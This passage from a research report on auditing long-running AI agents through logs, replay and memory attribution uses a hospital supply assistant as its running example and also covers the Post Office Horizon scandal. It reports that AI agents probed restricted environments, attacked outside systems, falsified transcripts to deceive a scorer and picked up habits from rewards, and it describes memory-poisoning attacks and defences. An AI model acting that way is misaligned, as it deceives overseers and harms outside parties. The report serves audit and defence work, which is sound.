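The researchers' remit did not cover whether training had produced the behaviour, but OpenAI looked into it. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is good evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to the board.

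OpenAI also searched millions of records from past training and testing. In training, some agents had received rewards after breaking into parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to use. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model. The rewards could explain the increase, but so could the model becoming more capable and persistent during the same run. Repeating the training without those rewards would be a stronger test.

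In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave the agents the instructions and harness it uses in its coding product, and their tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. So the setup had a large effect, whatever the training had contributed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation, including checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

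### Why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins

The habit of mentioning goblins was harmless, and OpenAI got closer to its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word "goblin" in their checks. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch. Nobody was very worried, and the investigation went no further until GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often.

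The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. It accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT. This ruled out a general fashion for the word, which would have spread more evenly. It didn't yet show that training was the cause, because the instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, and that alone might have led a model to mention goblins.

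OpenAI therefore looked at how it had trained the personality. It compared answers to the same task that did and didn't mention goblins or gremlins, and checked how each reward had scored them. The reward for being nerdy tended to score answers that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If OpenAI had compared answers to different tasks, goblins might have seemed to earn high scores only because they appeared more often in tasks where every answer scored well.

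OpenAI still had to explain why goblins appeared in replies without the Nerdy personality, since the reward had never applied to those replies. It tracked replies with and without the personality during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy replies to the others. It also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. Some training examples come from earlier models' output, so a habit that one model learned from a reward could pass to the next through those examples, much as NELL learned from its own mistakes.

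OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. The drop doesn't confirm that the reward was the cause, because withdrawing the personality also removed the playful instructions. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, but its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the goblin examples from the training data, so a later model trained without either could provide a decisive test.

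Outsiders could tell that something was wrong but not why. OpenAI had added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding product. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that, the day before OpenAI published its explanation, the business professor Ethan Mollick inferred from the instruction that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. To trace the habit to the reward, he would have needed OpenAI's training records.

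The habit was also unusually easy to search for, because it was the use of a particular word. If the hospital's assistant stopped asking the pharmacist about substitute drugs, an auditor would have no word to count and would have to find every substitution and check whether the assistant had asked the pharmacist first.

### Horizon: twenty years of disputed accounts

Fujitsu supplied and ran Horizon, the system that records sales and cash in Post Office branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person in charge of the branch. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

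A sub-postmaster who thought the system was wrong could see only a few weeks of transactions on the branch terminal. Fujitsu kept fuller data, but the Post Office had to request it, and its contract allowed a limited number of requests a year before it had to pay extra. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal found many cases in which nobody had obtained the full data or examined it for errors. English courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu held most of the evidence that could have overturned this presumption.

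A group of 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, eventually got access to much of it through the High Court. One important source was Fujitsu's Known Error Log, in which its engineers described faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office's lawyers had dismissed the log as a red herring, but it helped the claimants' expert show that faults, including one that affected branches from 2000 to 2006, had caused false shortfalls. Thousands of earlier versions of the log's entries were disclosed only after the hearings had ended.

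The records could also be altered. In the *Horizon Issues* judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert, edit and delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. In the older version of Horizon, they could make an insertion look like the sub-postmaster's own work. Until July 2015, the logs for the most powerful user accounts showed when an engineer had logged on and off but not what the engineer had done, so no later investigation could fully recover those actions.

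Fraser found that the older version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that faults had caused shortfalls many times. But the trial covered the system in general, and the parties settled before any trial of what had caused each claimant's losses. The Post Office's expert had estimated from averages that faults were very unlikely to explain the claimants' shortfalls, but Fraser rejected the calculation. An average across all branches is a poor guide to branches that are in dispute because their accounts went wrong.

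The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the prosecutions had depended on Horizon's data and the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose the problems with it. The court did not have to identify the fault behind each shortfall. In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more convictions instead of waiting for separate appeals. The cause of the missing money at many branches will probably never be known.

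In the first volume of its report, published in 2025, the public inquiry concluded that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the older system could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate". In July 2023, the inquiry had to postpone the evidence of a leading Fujitsu engineer because the Post Office had only just disclosed thousands of documents.

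### Time, access and the quality of the logs

| | Hugging Face | Goblins | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period to explain | About a week | About six months | About twenty years |
| Main records | Nearly complete transcripts, with reasoning | Replies, training answers and reward scores | Transactions, fault logs and incomplete access logs |
| Who read them | OpenAI, and outsiders on its terms | OpenAI | Fujitsu, and outsiders after a lawsuit |
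| Time to a detailed public explanation | About six weeks | About five months | About twenty years |
| Main thing still unknown | How far training caused the behaviour | Whether removing the reward cures the habit | What caused many individual shortfalls |

The amount of material is not the main reason Horizon was so much harder. If the Hugging Face transcripts averaged five million tokens each, they contained about 6.5 billion tokens, a fifth of what the hospital's assistant would process in twenty years at 50 tokens a second. Reading all of the assistant's transcripts at the same cost per token would cost about $2 million, which is a lot for a dispute about gloves but affordable after a serious accident.

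Age makes an investigation harder mainly because evidence and people disappear. Wijk and colleagues could question nine OpenAI researchers and ask for missing data while the people who understood it were still there, but the main model became unavailable to them within weeks. An auditor in 2046 investigating a decision that the assistant made in 2031 might find that the model, the engineers and the supplier were all gone.

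Owning the records had mixed effects. OpenAI could trace the goblins to a reward because it owned the training records, and it had every reason to solve the problem. The Post Office and Fujitsu also had far better access than the sub-postmasters, but admitting that Horizon was faulty would have undermined the Post Office's prosecutions and its demands for money. In the hospital, the assistant's records might show that 40 boxes of morphine reached ward 6 while the ward manager insists that they never arrived. If only the vendor can read the detailed logs, the manager is in much the same position as a sub-postmaster. The rules on who keeps such logs, and for how long, would then matter more than the skill of the hospital's investigators.

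### What one case can prove

A single well-documented case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. One altered transcript shows that agents can falsify the record of their own actions, and one remote insertion refuted the claim that nobody could change a branch's accounts. The 7% of transcripts with false entries came from agents that were trying to deceive a scorer, so that rate would be a poor estimate of how often a supply assistant makes false entries.

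Records alone also usually can't show what would have happened if one thing had been different. OpenAI's comparison of answers to the same task came close, because it held the task fixed while the wording varied. In the Hugging Face case, impossible tasks, long running times and messages from other agents occurred together, and OpenAI attributes the attack to the combination. Formal attribution methods are meant to separate such causes, but they need a system that somebody can still run.

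Published investigations are also a biased sample. A company is more likely to publish an investigation that found a cause than one that didn't, and a habit that nobody notices is never investigated. OpenAI found the goblins partly because one researcher happened to have seen a few and asked for the word to be checked. Estimating how often this kind of search succeeds would require a list of every odd habit that OpenAI's staff had looked into, including those they never explained.

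## Which records to keep so that old decisions can be explained

A hospital that starts its assistant in 2026 can choose which records to keep, unlike the people who investigated Horizon and the Hugging Face attack. It has to choose early, because nobody can later record a decision that left no trace.

### One order and the records behind it

Suppose that on 9 May 2033 the assistant orders 4,000 pairs of latex gloves for ward 6 without sign-off, and a patient has a severe allergic reaction. Years later, an auditor wants to know why nobody approved the order. The assistant skipped sign-off because a search of the memory store returned the note from the 2029 outbreak ("Ward 6 may order gloves without sign-off"), and it chose latex because the stock database wrongly showed that latex-free gloves were unavailable. The auditor needs a different record to establish each of these causes.

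| Record | What it shows about this order | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | The ward's request, the full text the model read and its reply | Whether the ward asked for latex |
| Retrieved memories | The search returned the note from 2029 | Whether the assistant relied on an old permission or ignored the rule |
| Writes to the store, with provenance | The manager's original message limited the permission to the outbreak | Whether the manager granted a lasting permission or the assistant turned it into one |
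| Tool results | The database showed no latex-free gloves | Whether the assistant chose badly or had the wrong data |
| Versions of the model, instructions, harness and tools | The sign-off rule in force that day, and the model that applied it | Whether the order broke a rule at the time |
| Random seeds and sampling settings | How the software chose among possible words | Whether a rerun came out differently by chance |
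| Periodic snapshots | The whole store as it stood that month | Which other notes the search could have returned |

A copy of the store can't replace a record of what the model read. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent whose software assembles a new block of background text for the model each time, limited by default to 8,000 characters. If the material is too long, the software cuts the lowest-priority parts. A warning about latex allergies could therefore have been in the store in 2033 without reaching the model.

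Settings are worth recording for a similar reason. Springdrift halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days by default, but it calculates the reduction only when it reads the fact and does not change the stored figure. Under that rule, the four-year-old glove note would have had almost no weight, but an auditor who saw only the stored figure would think it had full weight.

### Why the agent shouldn't be the only one keeping records

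Even a detailed log may be useless if the agent wrote all of it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make the claim checkable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments in March 2026, and fixes the version of the policy, the records to consult and the rule for reaching a verdict. The agent writes one of the records. A separate server logs the permissions that people grant, and a mail gateway logs every delivery. Four emails then turn out differently:

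- All three records agree on the recipient and the attachment, and a person granted permission beforehand. This email followed the policy.
- The agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the server's complete log contains no permission. This email broke the policy, so the claim is false.
- The agent's log names no permission, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Nobody can tell whether the email followed the policy.
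- The gateway delivered four emails, but the agent's log, whose signatures are all valid, contains three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account.

Although Zhao made up these records for teaching and nobody has yet tested the method on a real agent, its logic is sound. One violation refutes a claim about every email, but confirming the claim takes evidence that no violation is missing from the records. If an agent can leave an action out of its log, the log looks the same whether or not the action happened, so reading it more carefully won't help.

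Every month, the hospital could compare the assistant's log with some independent records it already has, such as suppliers' invoices, payments and the pharmacy's own list of approvals. An invoice with no matching order in the log would suggest that the log is incomplete. If a logged order has no invoice, it might never have reached the supplier.

An agent's log can be wrong without any deceit. *Hearsay* (2026) tested logs that harnesses write about their own agents, and judged that 33 of 395 would mislead a reader. One harness, SWE-agent, produced 31 of the 33. Among other faults, it left out some tool calls that the model had made in parallel and stored its own messages as if the model had written them. The overall rate of 8% is a poor guide to other harnesses, so a hospital should test the one it buys.

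### Append-only logs and hash chains

In an append-only log, software adds entries at the end and never changes or removes earlier ones. If the hospital withdraws the glove permission in 2034, the log gains an entry for the withdrawal and keeps the one from 2029. An auditor can then see what the permission was and how long it lasted.

That rule binds the software, but an administrator might still be able to edit the file. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of text, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the hash of entry number *n* is

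*h*ₙ = SHA-256( *h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *e*ₙ ),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function, *e*ₙ is the content of the entry and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes "latex" to "vinyl" in the order of 9 May 2033, that entry no longer matches its hash. Replacing the hash breaks the link to the next entry, and so on up to the present.

An administrator who can edit one entry can also quickly recalculate every later hash. The hospital therefore has to deposit the latest hash regularly with someone the administrator doesn't control. Once an outsider holds the hash from 31 May 2033, nobody can alter earlier entries without creating a mismatch. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so daily deposits for twenty years would total about 234 kilobytes.

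The deposits also help reveal when entries are missing from the end of a log. *PerceptFence* (2026) uses a plain hash chain and acknowledges that its check would accept a log missing its latest entries, because the remaining ones still fit together. With daily deposits, an administrator could delete only the entries made since the last deposit without being caught.

A hash cannot reveal an event that was never logged. Zhao reports a test from *Hearsay* in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a harness's log of its own activity. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28.

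Gaps also occur when the recorder fails. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that by default lets the agent continue when recording fails. That is sensible for an urgent saline order. For morphine, the hospital might prefer the assistant to stop until recording works again, since an unrecorded order could do more harm than a delayed one. In both cases someone should get an alert, because a recorder that fails unnoticed in 2028 could leave years of decisions unexplained.

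### Rebuilding the store as it stood in 2033

With a complete log, the hospital doesn't need to save the whole store every day. Call the store at the last snapshot *z*₀ and the logged changes since then *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on. Software applies the changes in order,

*z*ᵢ = *A*( *z*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ ),

where *A* carries out one change, such as adding or withdrawing a note. To recover the store of 9 May 2033, an auditor starts from the snapshot of 1 May and applies just over a week of changes. Without snapshots, the auditor would have to start in 2026, and a damaged entry from 2028 could spoil everything after it.

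The log must record the result of each change as well as the instruction for it. Suppose the entry for 3 May shows only that a model condensed the notes on gloves. The auditor would have to run the model again and might get different notes. If the entry contains the new text, software can rebuild the store without a model.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) applies this idea to everything an agent does. The agent's current state is the result of replaying its log, which includes every response from a model or tool. The paper's demonstration, an investigation of three imaginary companies, uses 103 model calls and produces 671 log entries. It runs on responses saved in advance, so it shows that the record-keeping works, but not that it would keep working through years of ordinary use.

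The original records can also help repair a store that has drifted. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the notes with an append-only log at intervals and correcting them. If each nightly rewrite adds an error of at most *ε*, the total error after twenty years could reach 7,305*ε*. With a correction every 30 nights, the limit would be about 30*ε*, plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. The paper does not test this method, which depends on that leftover error staying small. A model that misreads the log could introduce new mistakes while removing old ones.

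### What Springdrift's 23 days showed

Springdrift combines most of these ideas in a working agent. It has ten append-only stores for records such as facts, tasks, past cases and e-mails. In each work cycle, it logs model calls, tool calls, safety decisions and jobs handed to other agents, and links each to the step that caused it. Software saves the complete state every five minutes by default, using Git, a program that tracks versions of files. A separate audit program reads the logs without access to the running agent.

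Brady ran one copy of an agent for 23 days in 2026, as its only operator. The agent made 3,797 tool calls, used seven models and wrote 24,035 entries to its main log. Its stores took up 41.3 megabytes in total. At that rate, twenty years of records would fill about 13 gigabytes, so keeping detailed records for an agent of this size is practical and cheap.

The evidence that an auditor could explain the agent's decisions is much weaker. Brady describes a single cycle, from 28 March, in which the agent made six model calls and five tool calls in 56 seconds. The logs show which checks it passed, which model it used and what it did. But Brady built the system, chose the example and already knew what had happened. A stronger test would ask a stranger to explain randomly chosen decisions from the logs, then compare the answers with an independent record. Brady also did not rigorously check accuracy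 or test whether the design would still work after years of growing files.

The cycle in Brady's example was about faulty records. The agent had noticed that some of its cycles still had the status "pending" and a count of zero tokens, although its tools had run and returned data. Two weeks earlier, it had found that the previous day's cycle records were missing. It could tell because another store still held 20 entries from that day. An append-only design prevents changes to existing entries, but it doesn't guarantee that the software writes every entry.

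Springdrift also depends on its own software for nearly everything an auditor would read. Git links its saved versions with hashes, but the operator could replace the whole history unless someone else held a copy. Sending copies to another server is optional.

### Why a complete log may not replay

An auditor can replay a decision by playing back the recorded responses or by running the model again. Playback gives the same result every time. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) played back six recorded failures without calling a model and got identical results in 20 repetitions. Recording added only 23 microseconds each time the agent used a model or tool, although the tests used simulated models. Playback is a good check that the log is complete and that the surrounding software still works. It can't show how likely the model was to order latex gloves, because it reads the model's answer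 from the log.

Finding that out takes a rerun, which can differ from the original even if the hospital has kept everything. One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In a common format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Vendors process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order. According to *AgentReplay* (2026), such differences can change which word a model produces even when the software always picks the most probable one.

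A changed word becomes part of the model's later input, so a tiny difference can lead to a different decision. Suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing when a decision is rerun. A 5,000-token decision would then come out word for word the same only 61% of the time (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

Keeping the random seed doesn't solve this. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends recording it but warns that neither a remote service nor a local model is certain to repeat its output exactly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model did replay exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. The hospital can't create those conditions for a model that only the vendor can run.

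The vendor will probably also have withdrawn the 2033 model by 2046, and rerunning the decision on its successor would give evidence about the successor, not the original. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls such a rerun a new experiment rather than a reproduction. A hospital with enough bargaining power could ask the vendor to deposit the weights with a trusted third party, but someone would still need chips and software that could run them, and newer chips may round numbers differently. Small rounding differences are usually acceptable because an auditor usually wants to know how often the model would have made the same choice, and a hundred slightly different reruns can measure that better than one exact rerun.

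Outside services disappear too. If the supplier's website has closed, the rerun has to use the site's recorded replies, which cover only the questions the assistant asked in 2033. If the assistant now asks for the price of vinyl gloves instead, no recorded reply exists. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore requires a rule, set in advance, for requests that have no recorded match. The rerun should also have no connection to the live ordering system. Ding and colleagues describe how agents restored from a saved state can repeat actions they have already taken, so an audit of the glove order could order another 4,000 pairs.

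### Storing 130 gigabytes and reading them

A token of English text takes up roughly four bytes, so the assistant's 32 billion tokens would come to about 130 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Springdrift's logs took up a similar 3.8 bytes per token processed. The hospital's total would grow if it saved the full input to every model call, because much of that input repeats from call to call. In Springdrift's example cycle, the final response took 40,756 tokens of input and produced 189. Saving each repeated passage once and referring back to it would avoid most of that growth.

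Snapshots of weights are far larger. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes, slightly more than all the text from twenty years. If the assistant learned by changing its weights, daily full snapshots would add up to about 1,000 terabytes over twenty years. Weekly or monthly snapshots would cost less to store, but the hospital would have no readable list of the changes between them, as it does for notes. It would have to repeat the training since the last snapshot to rebuild the weights for a particular day, and rounding errors could affect the result too.

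The files must also stay readable. NovaFabric takes the good precaution of storing its records as plain files, so software can rebuild any database from them. But its main program grew from 63 commands to 150 between June and October 2026, and making the file format permanent was still on its to-do list. A hospital should keep a description of the format with the files and check every few years that current software can open them.

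The main difficulty is reading the records. The 32 billion tokens are about 24 billion words, which would take one person about 820 years to read at 240 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year. An ordinary database search can answer some questions, such as which orders from ward 6 lacked sign-off. Judging whether each order was reasonable requires reading, and other AI systems would have to do most of it.

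AI systems that read the records make mistakes, as the analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation did. Even a fairly accurate reader would leave people with a lot of checking. Suppose an assistant placed a million orders in twenty years, of which 100 were improper, and an AI reader flags 95% of the improper orders and 1% of the proper ones. It would flag 95 improper orders and about 10,000 proper ones. A person who spent five minutes on each flagged order would need about 840 hours to check them all.

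The five it missed would be harder to find, because they are scattered among 990,000 orders that nobody has checked. The hospital could estimate the reader's miss rate by planting known improper orders in a copy of the log. This works only if the planted cases resemble the real ones. A reader built on the same model as the assistant may also miss whatever the assistant missed.

### How long the law requires records to last

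The European Union's AI Act sets record-keeping rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A July 2026 amendment postponed these rules, as Zhao notes. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The periods below come from the Act as adopted in 2024.

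| Article | Who it applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whoever designs the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 18 | The provider, such as the vendor | Keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
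| 26 | The deployer, such as the hospital | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

These periods are short compared with a working life of twenty years. If the hospital kept its logs for only six months, its records of the glove order could be gone by the end of 2033. The ten-year documents would describe how the system worked in general, but not why it placed a particular order. The Act sets six months as a minimum and requires a period that suits the system's purpose, but it largely leaves the companies and hospitals involved to decide how long that is.

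An assistant that only orders supplies may not count as high-risk under the Act, whose list includes software that decides which emergency patients to treat first but not software for buying gloves. Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a given dispute, so a hospital could comply with it and still be unable to show who approved an order.

Records of donated blood must be kept much longer. EU rules require blood services and hospitals to keep the data that trace each unit from donor to recipient for at least 30 years, partly because an infection can take many years to be detected. If the assistant managed the blood stock, its earliest tracing records would still have to be kept after twenty years. They would show where each unit went, but not necessarily why the assistant sent it there.

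### Keeping records and deleting them

The strongest reason to keep records for decades is that people often learn late that a system has harmed them. Sub-postmasters who could see only a few weeks of transactions had little chance of challenging Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. A short retention period mainly protects whoever ran the system, since the person harmed usually has no other evidence.

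There are also serious reasons to delete records. The assistant's logs would contain patients' diagnoses, managers' complaints and two decades of detail about how individual employees worked. Anyone who stole the logs would get all of this at once, and the hospital might be tempted to use them to monitor staff. People may not know what the system has stored about them. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 entries in real chatbot memories, which found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking.

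The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data, and requires organisations to keep it no longer than they need. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for records that another law requires and for data needed in legal claims. These would cover the blood records, and probably the glove order once a claim was likely. They would be a weak basis for keeping every conversation for twenty years in case an auditor wanted it.

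Deleting an entry from an append-only log breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* describes a design that stores the sensitive text in encrypted form, separately from the fields that the chain covers. When the retention period ends, software clears the encrypted text and records the deletion in a new entry. The chain remains valid and still shows that a decision was made and what the outcome was, but if the explanation was in the deleted text, it is lost. The hash of a short text may also reveal the text. Unless the software mixes in a secret value before hashing, anyone with a list of patients could hash every name and look for a match.

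Deleting the original may leave copies elsewhere, such as in summaries or search indexes, as with ChatGPT's memory. Finding those copies requires records of where each item came from, so keeping good provenance records makes deletion easier as well as explanation. Of the works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 269 concern retrieval, but only 88 concern auditing and 66 forgetting.

A hospital can reduce the conflict by keeping some records longer than others. It could keep orders, supplier notes and software versions for the assistant's whole life, but replace patients' names with codes and delete the key to those codes sooner, unless a dispute is open. This wouldn't help in every case. The patient who reacted to the gloves in 2033 might ask the hospital to erase the records in 2034, before anyone suspected the assistant, and then need them for a claim in 2040.

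## Tracing a present decision to the experience behind it

Suppose the hospital has kept everything, including a copy of the 2033 model that still runs. The log lists the 20 notes the model read before it ordered gloves for ward 6 without sign-off, but most or all of them may have had no effect on the order. To find out which notes mattered, an auditor has to change them, rerun the model and see whether it still orders the gloves without sign-off.

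### Removing a memory and running the decision again

The simplest test removes one note, reruns the decision from the same saved state, and checks whether the assistant still skips sign-off. Let *N* be the full set of notes, and *v*(*S*) the probability that the assistant skips sign-off when it reads only the notes in *S*. The removal score of note *i* is

*d*ᵢ = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*).

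If the assistant skips sign-off in 90% of reruns with the note and 10% without it, the score is 0.8 and the note was a major cause. One rerun with the note and one without would prove little, because the model's output is partly random. With 100 of each, the auditor could just about distinguish a fall from 90% to 80% from chance. Detecting a fall from 90% to 89% would take more than 7,000 of each, which matters if drift comes from many notes that each have a tiny effect.

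The auditor also has to decide whether the software should search the store again after deleting a note. If it does, another note may take the deleted note's place, and the score then reflects the replacement as well. If the other 19 notes stay fixed, the score isolates the deleted note's effect, but the model reads a set of notes that the real system would never have produced.

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used removal to clean up memories that an attacker had corrupted through ordinary conversations. In one test, the planted notes taught the agent to change its answer whenever a multiple-choice question contained the word "food". The attack worked on 70% of the targeted questions with GPT-4o. Deleting the notes that scored highest on removal alone cut the success rate to 32%. Combining that score with a second one, which rises when a note contradicts others on the same subject,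 cut the rate to zero.

The combined method worked while planted notes made up no more than 20% of the memory. At 25%, the attack still succeeded on 60% of the questions after the clean-up, and at 50% it succeeded on 90%. Tan and colleagues think the planted notes had begun to reinforce one another, so deleting one left others that produced the same answer. The planted notes also looked less anomalous because they matched neighbouring notes.

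### When either of two notes would have been enough

The same problem can arise without an attacker. Suppose the store contains the note from the 2029 outbreak and a 2031 summary stating that ward 6's glove orders don't need approval. If either is enough to make the assistant skip sign-off, removing only one changes nothing, because the other is still there. Both score zero, although the assistant would have asked for sign-off if it had read neither.

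Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation, avoid this result. Imagine adding the notes one at a time in a random order and recording how much each changes the outcome when it arrives. A note's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

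Here *n* is the number of notes, |*S*| is the number in *S*, and the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out note *i*. The 2029 note and the summary can be added in two orders. In either order, the first raises the probability from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each has a value of one half.

But the auditor can't determine what to delete from a Shapley value alone. The table compares this case with one in which the assistant skips sign-off only if it reads both notes.

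| | Either note is enough | Both notes are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Skips sign-off with neither note | No | No |
| Skips sign-off with one note | Yes | No |
| Skips sign-off with both notes | Yes | Yes |
| Removal score of each note | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each note | ½ | ½ |

The hospital has to delete both notes if either one alone is enough to produce the decision, but only one if the decision requires both. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so the auditor should also look at the removal scores or at the outcomes for each combination of notes.

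In *MeClear*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved that removal scores miss redundant harmful memories, and tested estimated Shapley values as an alternative on 745 questions with planted faults. In 285 cases, two planted memories each caused the same error. Removal scores found 12.3% of these memories and led to a repaired answer in 6.3% of the cases, compared with 83.2% and 68.4% for Shapley values. Across all 745 cases, however, the Shapley method identified the planted memories and no others only 47.0% of the time, so a hospital that used it to find which notes caused an error would often flag harmless notes too.

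Redundancy among agents causes the same failure. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a setup in which every agent has an identical clone. Removing any one agent has no effect, because its clone does the same work.

The Shapley method could also work less well on a system that has run for many years. If *r* interchangeable memories cause a harm of size 1, each gets a share of 1/*r*. Yang and colleagues blame a memory only if its share of the harm exceeds 0.05, so with 20 or more such memories they would blame none. Their agent read only five memories at a time, but a twenty-year habit could easily appear in dozens.

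Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because *n* notes have 2ⁿ subsets. Five notes have 32 subsets, and 20 have 1,048,576. At 30 seconds per rerun, testing every subset of 20 notes would take about a year on one machine. Sampling 1,000 random orderings of the notes would take about a week, which may be reasonable after a severe allergic reaction but not for every purchase of gloves.

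### Why the existing log can't replace the reruns

The hospital has years of records showing which notes the assistant retrieved and how each decision turned out. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that if the software always retrieves the same number of notes, which is a common design, records like these are not enough to estimate every note's effect without rerunning anything.

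Suppose the assistant uses exactly two notes for every decision, and orders succeed 70% of the time. Without notes, it might succeed 50% of the time, with each note adding 10 percentage points, or only 30% of the time, with each note adding 20. Both explanations predict 70%, so another million decisions with two notes each would not distinguish between them. A standard statistical program would still produce a figure for each note, but the figure would depend on the program's assumptions.

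Behnam checked 14 memory benchmarks in 55 configurations and found that their logs weren't enough to work out the value of any individual memory. On one set of questions, the log was enough for 0.1% of memories. Varying the number of notes retrieved, and including some relevant but rarely used ones, raised that share to 79.7%. These changes lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on that set but raised it by 2.7 on another. A hospital could make them for routine stationery orders but not for drug orders, though it would then learn little about the notes used for drugs.

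Even a well-designed log gives only a note's average value over many decisions. The glove note may have been useful throughout the 2029 outbreak but harmful on one day in 2033, so explaining that day's order still requires rerunning the decision.

### Memories made from other memories

Suppose that software wrote the 2031 summary by condensing the 2029 note. The Shapley values would still be one half each, because the calculation does not account for where the notes came from. This equal split is misleading for a question about responsibility, since the summary would not exist without the 2029 note.

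With complete provenance, the auditor can remove the note and everything derived from it in one step, but this can remove too much. If the summary also contains a warning about latex allergies from another source, deleting the summary could change the order for a reason unrelated to sign-off. To avoid this, the auditor would have to rerun the model that wrote the summary, this time without the note.

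Measuring the note's full effect up to 2046 would be much harder. Without the note, the assistant might have placed different orders in thousands of later sessions, received different replies and written different notes about them. There is no record of those replies because the assistant never placed those orders. The auditor can establish how the stored notes affected one decision, but usually can't determine how an experience affected the whole later history.

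The sources may also be gone. If the hospital deleted the original conversation to protect someone's privacy, a removal test could still show that the summary caused the order, but not whether a manager had granted a lasting permission or the software had recorded one that nobody granted.

### DriftGuard: causal testing before the system goes live

Rerunning a decision for every retrieved note is too slow while a ward is waiting for supplies. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does the reruns in advance and trains a smaller model to predict their results. It uses "memory drift" to mean an adversarial or misleading memory that changes what an agent does, which is narrower than the meaning of "drift" in this report.

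The preparation works as follows:

1. Software restores an agent to the moment before an action, with the memories it had retrieved.
2. The agent continues from there with its memories unchanged.
3. It continues again from the same point after a language model has rewritten one memory, removing any suspected harmful instruction but keeping the useful facts.
4. Software compares the two runs. It records whether the next action changed, whether a successful attack disappeared, whether a breach of policy disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded.
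5. It repeats the comparison three times for each memory and takes the majority result for each of the four questions.

Pan and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the four results from what is known before the action. In live use, this model scores each retrieved memory, and another model rewrites any memory whose highest score passes a threshold. This added about 1.5 seconds per task, while testing the memories directly took roughly 20 times as long.

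The training and test data came from three sets of attacks on agents' memories. One involved patient records, one involved planning a car's movements, and the third mixed six types of attack. The table gives results for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, with each detector set to raise a false alarm on 10% of harmless memories. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Test set | Harmful share of memories | Found by DriftGuard | Found by Claude Opus 5 | DriftGuard alerts that are correct |
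|---|---|---|---|---|
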